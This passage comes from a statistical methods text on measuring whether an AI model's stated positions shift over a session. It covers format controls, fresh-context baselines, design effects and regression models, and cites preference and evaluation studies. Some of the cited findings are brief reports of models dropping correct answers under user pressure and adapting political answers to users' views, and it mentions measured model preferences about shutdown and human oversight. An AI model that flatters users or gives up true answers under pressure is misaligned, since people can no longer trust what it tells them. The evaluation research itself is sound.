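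$$\text{change in position} = \frac{\Delta_F - \Delta_R}{2}, \qquad \text{change in readiness to agree} = \frac{\Delta_F + \Delta_R}{2}$$

The split that Meyer and colleagues made between trait and response bias can also be applied to changes. If agreement with the original statement rises by 23 points and agreement with the reversed version falls by 7, the position has moved by 15 points and the readiness to agree has risen by 8. The two versions need separate sessions so that neither answer can affect the other.

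The precaution matters because a model's answers can depend on the format of the questions. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin also describes a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that GPT models had shown in moral dilemmas.

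The test detects different effects depending on where the labels change. Reversing them throughout half the sessions, so that A means "agree" in some sessions and "disagree" in others, shows whether the model favours a letter. If A changes its meaning only in the last question, the test shows whether the model picked up a habit of answering A during the session. The result would look the same if the model misread the last question, so the new meaning of the labels should be conspicuous.

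Lin recommends designs that cross the content of a question with format features such as its labels and the order of its options. Averaging over the resulting versions removes format effects only if those effects are equally large in both directions.

### Removing or replacing the model's own answers

In most sessions, the subject matter is in the questions, while the model's own answers show the expected format. Editing only the answers should therefore remove much of what the model could have learned about that format.

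In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models reply to later messages in real chatbot conversations. The models saw either the full history, a history with each of the earlier replies cut to a one-sentence summary, or one with each reply replaced by a placeholder. GPT-5 judged the new replies. Those written with summaries were often as good as those written with the full history, or better, while those written with placeholders were somewhat worse. With summaries in the history, the median reply was also about 25% shorter. This fits format adaptation, since the short replies in the history serve as examples of how long a reply should be.

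Huang and colleagues also looked for harmful carryover, such as a bug or a false fact repeated from an earlier reply. A second model, acting as judge, flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the three most common kinds, which made up 96 of the 104, they replaced all the earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code. The judge then flagged none of the new replies.

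So a long history alone did not produce these errors. This is less striking than it sounds because a model can't repeat a bug that is no longer in its context, and some flagged replies would probably have passed on a second attempt even with the original history. GPT-5.2 also hadn't written the earlier replies, which came from logged conversations. The study measured the quality of replies, not opinions.

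Removing the model's earlier answers does not always help. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which the user reveals the instructions bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it regenerate its last reply. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall.

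Li and colleagues checked whether the shorter history explained the change by repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the short and long versions raised the score by almost the same amount, 0.069 and 0.068. The increase apparently came from the content or form of the earlier replies rather than their length.

A model may perform worse after its earlier answers are removed because it needed information in them. This is common in coding, where later work builds on earlier work, but less common in questionnaires. Removing answers is therefore easier to interpret as a control for opinions than for the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

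An evaluator can replace the model's earlier answers with someone else's instead of deleting them. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcript of a real flight with 36 exchanges. Each model saw its own earlier replies in half the runs and what the real controllers had said in the other half.

The effect of a model's own earlier answers depended on the instructions. With the most restrictive of five prompts, the models kept answering "Roger", and each "Roger" in the history seemed to make another more likely. Replacing the models' answers in the history with the real replies raised the similarity of new answers to the controllers' wording from 0.159 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a gain in all nine models. With the least restrictive prompt, the similarity was 0.244 with either history.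 These figures are for runs that also included a sample transcript from another flight. An evaluator who finds that a model's earlier answers have no effect under one set of instructions therefore shouldn't assume the same under another.

Controllers often give wind and air-pressure readings, and models that had seen real replies began to give such readings too, inventing the values because they didn't have the actual ones. Their average rating fell from 2.9 to 2.4 on a five-point scale for avoiding invented information. A replacement history is thus another set of examples. An evaluator who replaces a model's verdicts with balanced ones is measuring its response to balanced verdicts, not to the absence of verdicts.

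Seeing its own first answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice and answered again. It changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. A before-and-after comparison within one conversation could miss about half the changes. Measuring the initial stance in separate sessions avoids this problem.

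If both the content and the form of the model's earlier answers matter, removing those answers can't distinguish the effect of a learned format from the effect of the arguments they contain. The control proposed for the essays about Putin, which attributes the same text to the user, tests only whether authorship matters.

### Asking again in another form

A free-text question needs its own fresh-context baseline. Suppose that in fresh contexts 55% of the model's free-text answers support charging drivers, and after the session 63% do, a shift of 8 points. Comparing that 63% with the 40% from the agree/disagree version would mix the effect of the session with the difference between the two ways of asking.

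*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) prompted models to reconsider straight after their first answer, and acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effect of this prompt from that of the conversation before it. As a control, it suggests putting the original question and the new instruction together in a new session.

If an evaluator wants several follow-up measures, each should start from its own copy of the session. *Knowledge After Collapse* used copies in this way after models had given up a correct answer under pressure. It also compared partial histories, which show more than a complete reset. For 46 cases with Llama 3.2 3B, the number of correct answers depended on what remained in view:

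| History in view | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 16 |
| Original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None (fresh context) | 41 |

The model did as well with a short neutral exchange as with no history, so the problem was not caused simply by having a prior conversation. Only the difference between 16 and 42 is statistically clear. An earlier run with a slightly different set-up gave a figure of 7 for the full conversation, which is a good reason to run all the conditions at the same time.

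Resetting the context removes good reasons for changing an answer along with bad ones. The researchers tried a rule that checked every reversed answer by asking again in fresh contexts. Across two models, it reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to 0. But in a separate set of cases, where the user had rightly corrected the model, it also reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to 0. An evaluator who treats every change that disappears after a reset as an artefact would also dismiss well-founded changes of stance.

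A reset can also bring back formatting problems. One DeepSeek model gave 62 correct answers out of 62 with its history and 54 in a fresh context. In three of the eight failures, the grading program rejected a correct answer because the model wrote a full sentence instead of a short value, so formatting explains part of the apparent gain in knowledge under pressure. The fresh prompt was also worded differently, so the lost history is only one possible reason for the longer answers.

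An action differs more from the original format than free text does. Gu and colleagues took the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics, where it separates what people say they want from what they choose. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared the two in three Claude models. They asked each model what it would like to talk about. Then they placed it in a virtual building with four rooms of letters, one each for its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

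If the models had had no preference, about 25% of the letters they read would have been on their favourite topics. The share was 42% for Claude Opus 4, 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so stated preferences predicted behaviour for two of the three models. When the researchers awarded coins for entering rooms, with the most for the room of criticism, Sonnet 4's share fell to 25%. Actions respond to incentives as well as preferences, so a session that changes a model's action may have changed how it weighs a reward rather than what it prefers.

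These models had no questionnaire session before they chose a room. To use the method as a control, an evaluator would measure the choice of letters with and without such a session and check whether the choice shifts toward the questionnaire answers.

### How far do different formats agree?

Asking in another format is a good test only if the formats measure much the same thing to begin with. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) tested eight models on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, using five prompt formats with five repetitions of each. In one format the models chose between two outcomes, and in another they predicted such a choice. In two more they were offered points in return for a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and Hung recorded where they stopped. In the fifth they gave an exchange rate between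 outcomes. Every prompt had a fresh context, so any disagreement comes from the formats and not from earlier prompts in a session.

Hung used *generalisability theory*, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. The resulting coefficient is the share of variation in the measured preferences that would hold up with new formats and new repetitions:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{p}}{\sigma^2_{p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{f}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_f n_r}}$$

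Here $\sigma^2_p = 0.0279$ is the variation in preferences that distinguishes one model from another in every format, $\sigma^2_f = 0.1963$ is the part that changes with the format, and $\sigma^2_e = 0.3279$ is the variation between repetitions. With $n_f = 5$ formats and $n_r = 5$ repetitions,

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131} = 0.348$$

It would take about 38 formats to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases. More runs hardly help, because even an unlimited number in the same five formats would give only 0.42. The part that changed with the format made up 88% of the model-specific variation in the real data, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data with no format effect.

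The formats fell into two families. Choosing between two outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two formats with rising costs correlated at 0.86. Between the families, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.29. The negative figure might come from a mistake in the direction of one scale, which Hung could not completely rule out, but the 0.01 correlation already shows almost no agreement. A second format from the same family is therefore a weak control, because it will tend to reproduce the first one's result.

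The coefficient is based on only five of the eight models, because Llama, Hermes and Claude returned too many unusable answers. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every scored item. Hung planned a format in which models would act on their preferences but never ran it, so the study can't show whether any of the five would have acted in line with its answers.

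The coefficient also measures only how the models differ from one another, so preferences they all share don't count toward it. But someone evaluating a single model usually wants to know its whole ranking of the 15 outcomes, including the preferences it shares with other models. Adding those preferences, together with the format effects that all models share, gives a coefficient of about 0.65 for the same five formats. At that level, results still differ too much between formats to treat one format as interchangeable with another. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 formats.

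If the 23-point shift in the traffic example doesn't appear in a second format, the shift may have been format adaptation, or the second format may measure something that the session didn't affect. Before relying on the second format, an evaluator can check that the model's answers in it respond to content at all, for instance by giving the model a strong argument for each side.

### Where the controls fail

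No filler is completely neutral. Even factual questions raised Llama 3.2's approval of code by 18 points in Temkit's experiment. In one test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified the Wikipedia passages in its history and apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". A model that treats the filler as its own malfunction may answer differently from one that has only read something irrelevant. Li and colleagues point out that repeating "Acknowledged" hundreds of times also creates a very regular pattern.

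A separate experiment by Tagliabue and Dung shows how much an irrelevant addition to a prompt can change a model's score. They gave models a wellbeing questionnaire with possible scores from 42 to 294, presenting each item in a fresh context. Asking Claude Opus 4 to put its reply in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Having Claude Sonnet 3.7 first rate a fictional dialogue for publication raised its score from 210 to 253. The dialogue was about self-doubt, so it was a poor neutral text for a wellbeing test, but the code block instruction had no such content. Using several unrelated fillers is safer than using one, because the spread between the resulting scores shows how large a shift irrelevant material can cause.

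Changing the format can also change the question. *Mind the Gap* (2026) took moral dilemmas in which a model had to choose one of two actions and added the answers "equal" and "depends". The original format tests which action the model picks when it must pick one, while the expanded format also tests whether it has a preference. If it has none, its forced choice may depend on the order or labels of the options, and a session could change which option it picks without changing any view. *Mind the Gap* left the two new answers out of the preference rankings and reported their frequency separately, which keeps a rise in indecision from being mistaken for a change in preference.

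Formats also differ in how often models answer. In Hung's data, 92% of replies were usable when the question stated the costs in words, but only 72% were when it asked for an exchange rate. An evaluator who compares the two formats is therefore partly comparing different sets of answered questions.

Finally, answers can agree across formats because training has given the model a stock reply. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if a model is trained to deny having feelings, its denials are no evidence that it has none, and that claims of suffering from a model trained to make them would be equally uninformative. More generally, Lin argues that scores can be reproducible without being valid.

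Human oversight was the only one of Hung's 15 outcomes with a coefficient above 0.80. On that outcome, the models differed from one another in much the same way across formats. Real differences in preference would produce this pattern, but so would different training policies at different companies. A stock reply can also look like a change of stance. For example, a session about a political dispute could trigger a standard neutral answer in agree/disagree questions, free text and actions, even if no argument in the session had any effect.

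### Can a shift in one format be a change of stance?

Suppose the evaluator has run all these controls, and the traffic material shifts only the model's agree/disagree answers. On one view, the model's stance has not changed, because a position on charging drivers is about drivers and cities and should show up however someone asks about it. Lin cites a theory of measurement on which a score is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A shift that depends on one set of labels gives little reason to think that anything beyond the response to those labels has changed. Lin adds that consistency within a session can't make up for this. If superficial features of the prompt determined the first answer, later answers may agree with it only because the model is keeping the conversation coherent.

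On the opposing view, stance is just the distribution of answers in a given context, so a shift in one format is a change of stance on the question in that format. The model may have no more general position that the shift could misrepresent. Tagliabue and Dung found that irrelevant additions changed the wellbeing scores, yet in nearly every condition the answers to 42 separately asked items remained consistent with one another. They compare this to a radio that jumps from one station to another. A shift confined to one format can also have consequences, for example if a company uses the model to approve or reject applications with a single word.

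The second view is right about predicting the model's behavior in a single format. Someone who will use the model only for one-word verdicts needs to know how it gives one-word verdicts, and results from other formats may be irrelevant. But readers told that the model now supports charging drivers will expect it to show that support when they discuss the subject with it in their own words, and an agree/disagree shift alone doesn't justify that expectation. Naming the format along with the preference, as Hung recommends, is enough when the claim is only about that format. To claim that the model now supports charging drivers, an evaluator also needs to find a shift in the same direction in a format from another family, measured against that format's own baseline.

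## How to plan sessions and count dependent answers

To measure the position a model expresses without any history, the evaluator should ask each question in a fresh context. To measure how the model answers after long use, the evaluator should run sessions that resemble that use. Measuring the effect of history requires both designs.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends deciding what claim a test should support before designing it, including which users the claim covers and whether it concerns single replies or whole conversations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends a style of interaction close to real use. The guidance covers tests of ability, not of how a model tends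 to behave, but the same reasoning applies to stance. Few people put 40 agree/disagree statements to a chatbot in a row, so a long questionnaire session isn't necessarily more realistic than a fresh context for each one.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used both designs in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a scripted user revealed an opinion over seven messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The rest opened with the question, to give a baseline without history. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and user, and counted refusals as a separate result. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else, a difference that fresh contexts alone could not have revealed.

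When measuring how a history affects one question, each session supplies only one useful answer, however many trials come before it. With 200 sessions, 200 fresh contexts and agreement near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference in agreement between the two extends about 10 points either way. Fresh contexts cost less, so it makes sense to run more of them. For a fixed budget, the estimate is most precise when the ratio of fresh contexts to sessions equals the square root of the ratio of a session's cost to a fresh context's. If a session costs 25 times as much as a fresh context, for example, the best ratio is five fresh contexts per session.

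### Memory, system prompts and model updates

Sessions and fresh contexts are comparable only if nothing else differs between them. Evaluators should turn off any memory that carries information between conversations, or use an API without it. They can check that memory is off by mentioning an invented fact in one conversation and asking about it in another.

The *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, should also be the same in every condition. Evaluators who use a programming interface can write their own or leave it out, but a company's chat app adds one that they may not be able to see, so results from the interface may not hold for the app. Timoneda wanted to describe the products people use, but accessed the three commercial systems through programming interfaces, which normally don't include the apps' instructions.

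Companies can also update a model without changing its name. Some offer dated versions that stay fixed, such as the GPT-5.5 version Timoneda used. If there is no dated version, the evaluator should run the conditions in random order over the same days. If all the fresh contexts run on Monday and all the sessions on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of history.

Asking the same few questions in a fresh context throughout the study can reveal a model update, but only if the update affects those answers. When Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, the average position stayed about the same, but the newer version had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to liberal users while still adapting them to conservative ones. Zhao lists other changes that can make earlier results outdated, including new filters, new sampling settings and changes in how requests are routed among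 servers.

### How much information a session provides

Because answers from the same session share a history, fifty of them usually tell us less than fifty from separate conversations.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures how alike the answers within a session are. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between sessions:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

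The within-session correlation is 0 when answers from the same session are no more alike than answers from different sessions, and 1 when all answers within each session are the same. Some questions get more agreement than others in every session, so the evaluator should subtract each question's average before calculating the correlation.

Let $m$ be the number of trials in each session. The variance of a session's average includes the variance of each answer and the covariance of every pair of answers. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the *design effect*:

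$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative about the average. For 1,000 answers at an ICC of 0.2:

- With 20 sessions of 50 trials, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the answers are worth about 93 independent ones.
- With 200 sessions of 5 trials, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so they are worth about 556.

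Longer sessions soon stop helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives how many answers $n$ a single group needs to be worth $n_0$ independent ones:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1 - \text{ICC})}{1 - n_0 \times \text{ICC}}$$

At an ICC of 0.2, 16 trials in one session count as four independent answers, and a session can never count as five, however many trials it has. Lengthening each of the 20 sessions from 50 trials to 100 would raise their total only from 93 independent answers to 96. But measuring how the model behaves at the fiftieth trial still requires sessions of at least 50 trials.

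Dependence also widens the range of plausible results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If the 100 answers came from five sessions of 20 trials with an ICC of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 21 independent answers, and the same method would give an interval of about 62% to 94%. This calculation is approximate because the design effect corrects the variance but doesn't turn dependent answers into a smaller set of independent ones, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out.

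Having few distinct questions can limit the evidence in the same way as having few sessions. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. More rows of this kind would show how a model handles variations of those nine sentences, but not how it handles other sentences. Similarly, a thousand answers to ten political questions can measure a model's positions on those questions precisely but provide little evidence about its politics in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on all similar questions.

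### When the design effect misleads

The formula assumes that the first and last answers in a session are as closely related as two neighbouring ones. If each answer depends mainly on the one before it, the relationship fades with distance. The last column of this table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours, 0.04 between answers two trials apart, 0.008 at three trials, and so on:

| How the 1,000 answers are divided | Worth if all pairs correlate at 0.2 | Worth if the correlation fades |
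|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh contexts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 sessions of 5 trials | 556 | 727 |
| 20 sessions of 50 trials | 93 | 672 |

An evaluator who measured the correlation between neighbours and put it into the formula would underestimate the long sessions by a factor of seven.

A safer method is to estimate the design effect from the session averages, which requires no assumption about how dependence fades. Suppose single answers have a variance of 1 after the evaluator subtracts each question's average. If the 50 answers in a session were independent, session averages would have a variance of 1 / 50 = 0.02. If the observed variance is 0.216, the design effect is 0.216 / 0.02 = 10.8. With only 20 sessions, this estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

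Dependence can also make an average more precise. If an "agree" makes the next "agree" less likely, as in the contrast Li and Ding found, high and low answers partly cancel out within each session. Differences in overall leniency between sessions make the average less precise, and either effect may be larger.

The formula gives the wrong correction for comparisons within a session. Suppose the evaluator randomly gives half the questions in each session one wording and half another. If a session raises agreement with both wordings equally, the increase cancels when the two are compared. If every pair of answers in a session correlates at 0.2, the variance of the difference is 20% smaller than it would be with independent answers. The drawback of this design is that answers to one wording may influence answers to the other.

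Near-deterministic answers can also make a result look far more precise than it is. If every session uses the same order and the model answers almost identically each time, the averages will hardly vary. But the evaluator will have measured one history many times, and other orders might give different results.

### How much difference correction makes

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examined 202 conversations between German-speaking users and chatbots, with 11,639 exchanges, each a message and its reply. It compared numerical measures of each exchange, such as how far its content had moved from the previous one, with labels that marked manipulative replies. When Schessl treated every exchange as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. After correction for dependence between exchanges, 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant.

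These figures come from a collection with only five users and one language. The share of findings that failed ranged from none to all depending on the kind of measure, though several kinds had three findings or fewer. Ignoring dependence can produce many false findings, but Schessl doesn't claim that the 42% figure applies to other studies.

Schessl proposes two corrections and counts a finding only if it passes both. The first reduces the sample size according to *autocorrelation*, the correlation between a value and the next one in the same conversation. If a measure has an average autocorrelation of $\rho$, the effective number of exchanges is

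$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

At an autocorrelation of 0.8, 200 exchanges give about as much information as 22 independent ones. A correlation of 0.15 between the measure and the labels would be significant with 200 independent exchanges (p = 0.03) but not with 22 (p = 0.51). The formula that gives 22 suits the average of a single series. For an association between two series, the usual formula replaces $\rho$ with the product of their autocorrelations. The 200 exchanges are then equivalent to about 44 independent ones if both autocorrelations are 0.8, and to the full 200 if the labels vary independently from one exchange to the next. Schessl's correction may therefore miss some real associations.

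The second correction is a *bootstrap* of whole conversations. The analyst draws 202 conversations at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the exchanges in each and recalculates the association. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the result depends on which conversations are in the sample. The method requires no assumption about how dependence fades within a conversation, but it does require different conversations to be independent, which is doubtful when the same five people produced all 202.

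Schessl also set aside 50 of the conversations to test findings from the other 152. Of the 44 findings that had survived correction, 25 replicated, compared with 9 of the 30 that had not. This is encouraging, but findings that survive a stricter test also tend to involve stronger associations, which would make them easier to replicate.

The effect of correcting for dependent answers varies with the data. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had models answer up to 116 survey questions while playing each of 2,700 invented people. When the researchers allowed for repeated questions and repeated people, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that correction made almost no difference in Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, because few votes concerned the same prompt. In Timoneda's study,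 the main results held after allowing for dependence within conversations, and the p-value for one small effect on refusals fell from 0.069 to 0.006.

Timoneda used *clustered standard errors*, which allow answers within a conversation to depend on one another in any way. They are unreliable when there are few conversations. According to *GYROval* (2026), about 50 groups is a standard minimum, and with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The design with 20 sessions of 50 trials therefore has too few sessions for this method, as well as a small effective sample size. A simple alternative is to calculate one average per session and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 averages.

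### Models with hidden states

Answers may also resemble one another because the language model switches between ways of behaving during a session. A *hidden Markov model* represents these as states that the analyst can't observe directly. Each state has its own probabilities for the possible answers, and after each trial there is a fixed chance of moving to another state. In an opinion session, the states might be stretches in which the language model mostly agrees, mostly disagrees or mostly declines to answer.

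*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to right and wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered reasoning questions in one running session and did coding tasks in another. To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted the first 70% of each session and predicted the rest. They chose three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT's coding, and one for the other two sessions, meaning the order of right and wrong answers there didn't help prediction.

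In Claude's reasoning session, the success rates in the three states were 95%, 66% and 16%. The probability of staying in the same state for the next question was between 94% and 98%, so a state lasted 16 to 45 questions on average.

It is doubtful whether these states came from the conversation history. The three-state model gave the remaining results a probability only about 1.2 times as high as the one-state model did for Claude's reasoning, and about 1.3 times as high for GPT's coding. A run of hard questions would also look like a bad state, and the study had no fresh-context answers to the same questions for comparison.

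Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that treating answers as independent can make results look too certain, because their model, which allows for dependence, gave wider intervals for Claude's reasoning than a model that assumes independence. But shuffling the results, which should have removed most of the dependence, made their model's interval slightly wider. In simulated data with independent answers, its interval was still nearly six times as wide as the other model's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from having more unknown quantities to estimate.

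### A regression for answers in a session

A regression can estimate several influences on an answer at once. Let $p_{st}$ be the probability that the model agrees on trial $t$ of session $s$, where it answers item $i$. A basic version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{st}}{1-p_{st}} = \alpha_i + \beta(t-1) + \gamma z_{s,t-1} + u_s$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $\alpha_i$ is the item's starting point, the log-odds of agreement in a fresh context.
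- $\beta$ is the change in log-odds for each further trial.
- $\gamma$ is the effect of the previous answer $z_{s,t-1}$, which is 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 on the first trial.
- $u_s$ is how much more or less the model agrees in this session than in an average one. If all sessions have the same instructions and the same model version, it should be 0 on the first trial, because the sessions have no different histories yet.

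Suppose the model agrees with an item half the time in fresh contexts, so $\alpha_i = 0$, and that $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. On trial 21 of an average session, the log-odds of agreeing are 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 after an "agree" and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 after a "disagree", so the model agrees 62% and 48% of the time, respectively.

Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model. NIST recommends such models for test results, partly because they separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a language model might agree half the time on each of two topics, but on one it always agrees with the same half of the statements and never with the rest, while on the other its answer to every statement varies between runs. The approach needs more assumptions than simple averages, and an ordinary fit gives no finite estimate of $\alpha_i$ for items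 with the same answer in every run. Evaluators should report those items separately or use a method that limits extreme estimates.

Each item's position must vary across sessions. If the question on nuclear power always comes tenth, the data can't show whether its low agreement is due to the question or to its position, because an equal decrease in the position effect $9\beta$ can cancel any increase in the item effect $\alpha_i$. Giving each session its own random order solves this. A single slope may still be too simple, because much of the adaptation to format may happen in the first few trials. Separate terms for trials 2 to 5 would show an early jump that a straight line would spread over the whole session.

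The previous-answer term is the hardest to interpret because it can pick up stable differences between sessions. Suppose a company sends half the sessions to a version of the model that agrees 80% of the time and half to one that agrees 20% of the time, and no answer affects any other. An "agree" then has an 80% chance of coming from the first version, so the answer after it is "agree" in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. After a "disagree", the figure is 32%. In a regression without $u_s$, this 36-point gap would look like strong carryover.

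Including $u_s$ helps, but short sessions contain little information for distinguishing a generally agreeable session from the effect of one answer on the next. Estimating a separate, unrestricted level for each session creates the opposite bias, because once an "agree" has contributed to the session's average, the remaining answers must average slightly lower, which looks like contrast. If the state changes slowly during a session, $\gamma$ absorbs the changes because $u_s$ stays constant. To find out whether the previous answer has an effect, the evaluator has to change it in copies of the same session, using the controls for separating stance from format.

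### What to report

ISED's guidance asks evaluators to report the model version, settings, system prompts and confidence intervals. A study that uses sessions should also state:

- the reset policy, including when each new conversation began and whether any memory carried over;
- the orders used, and the number of sessions with each;
- the full transcripts, so that others can recount the answers;
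- the number of unparseable answers at each position, with refusals counted separately;
- the first-trial results, shown separately because only those answers had no earlier trials in view.
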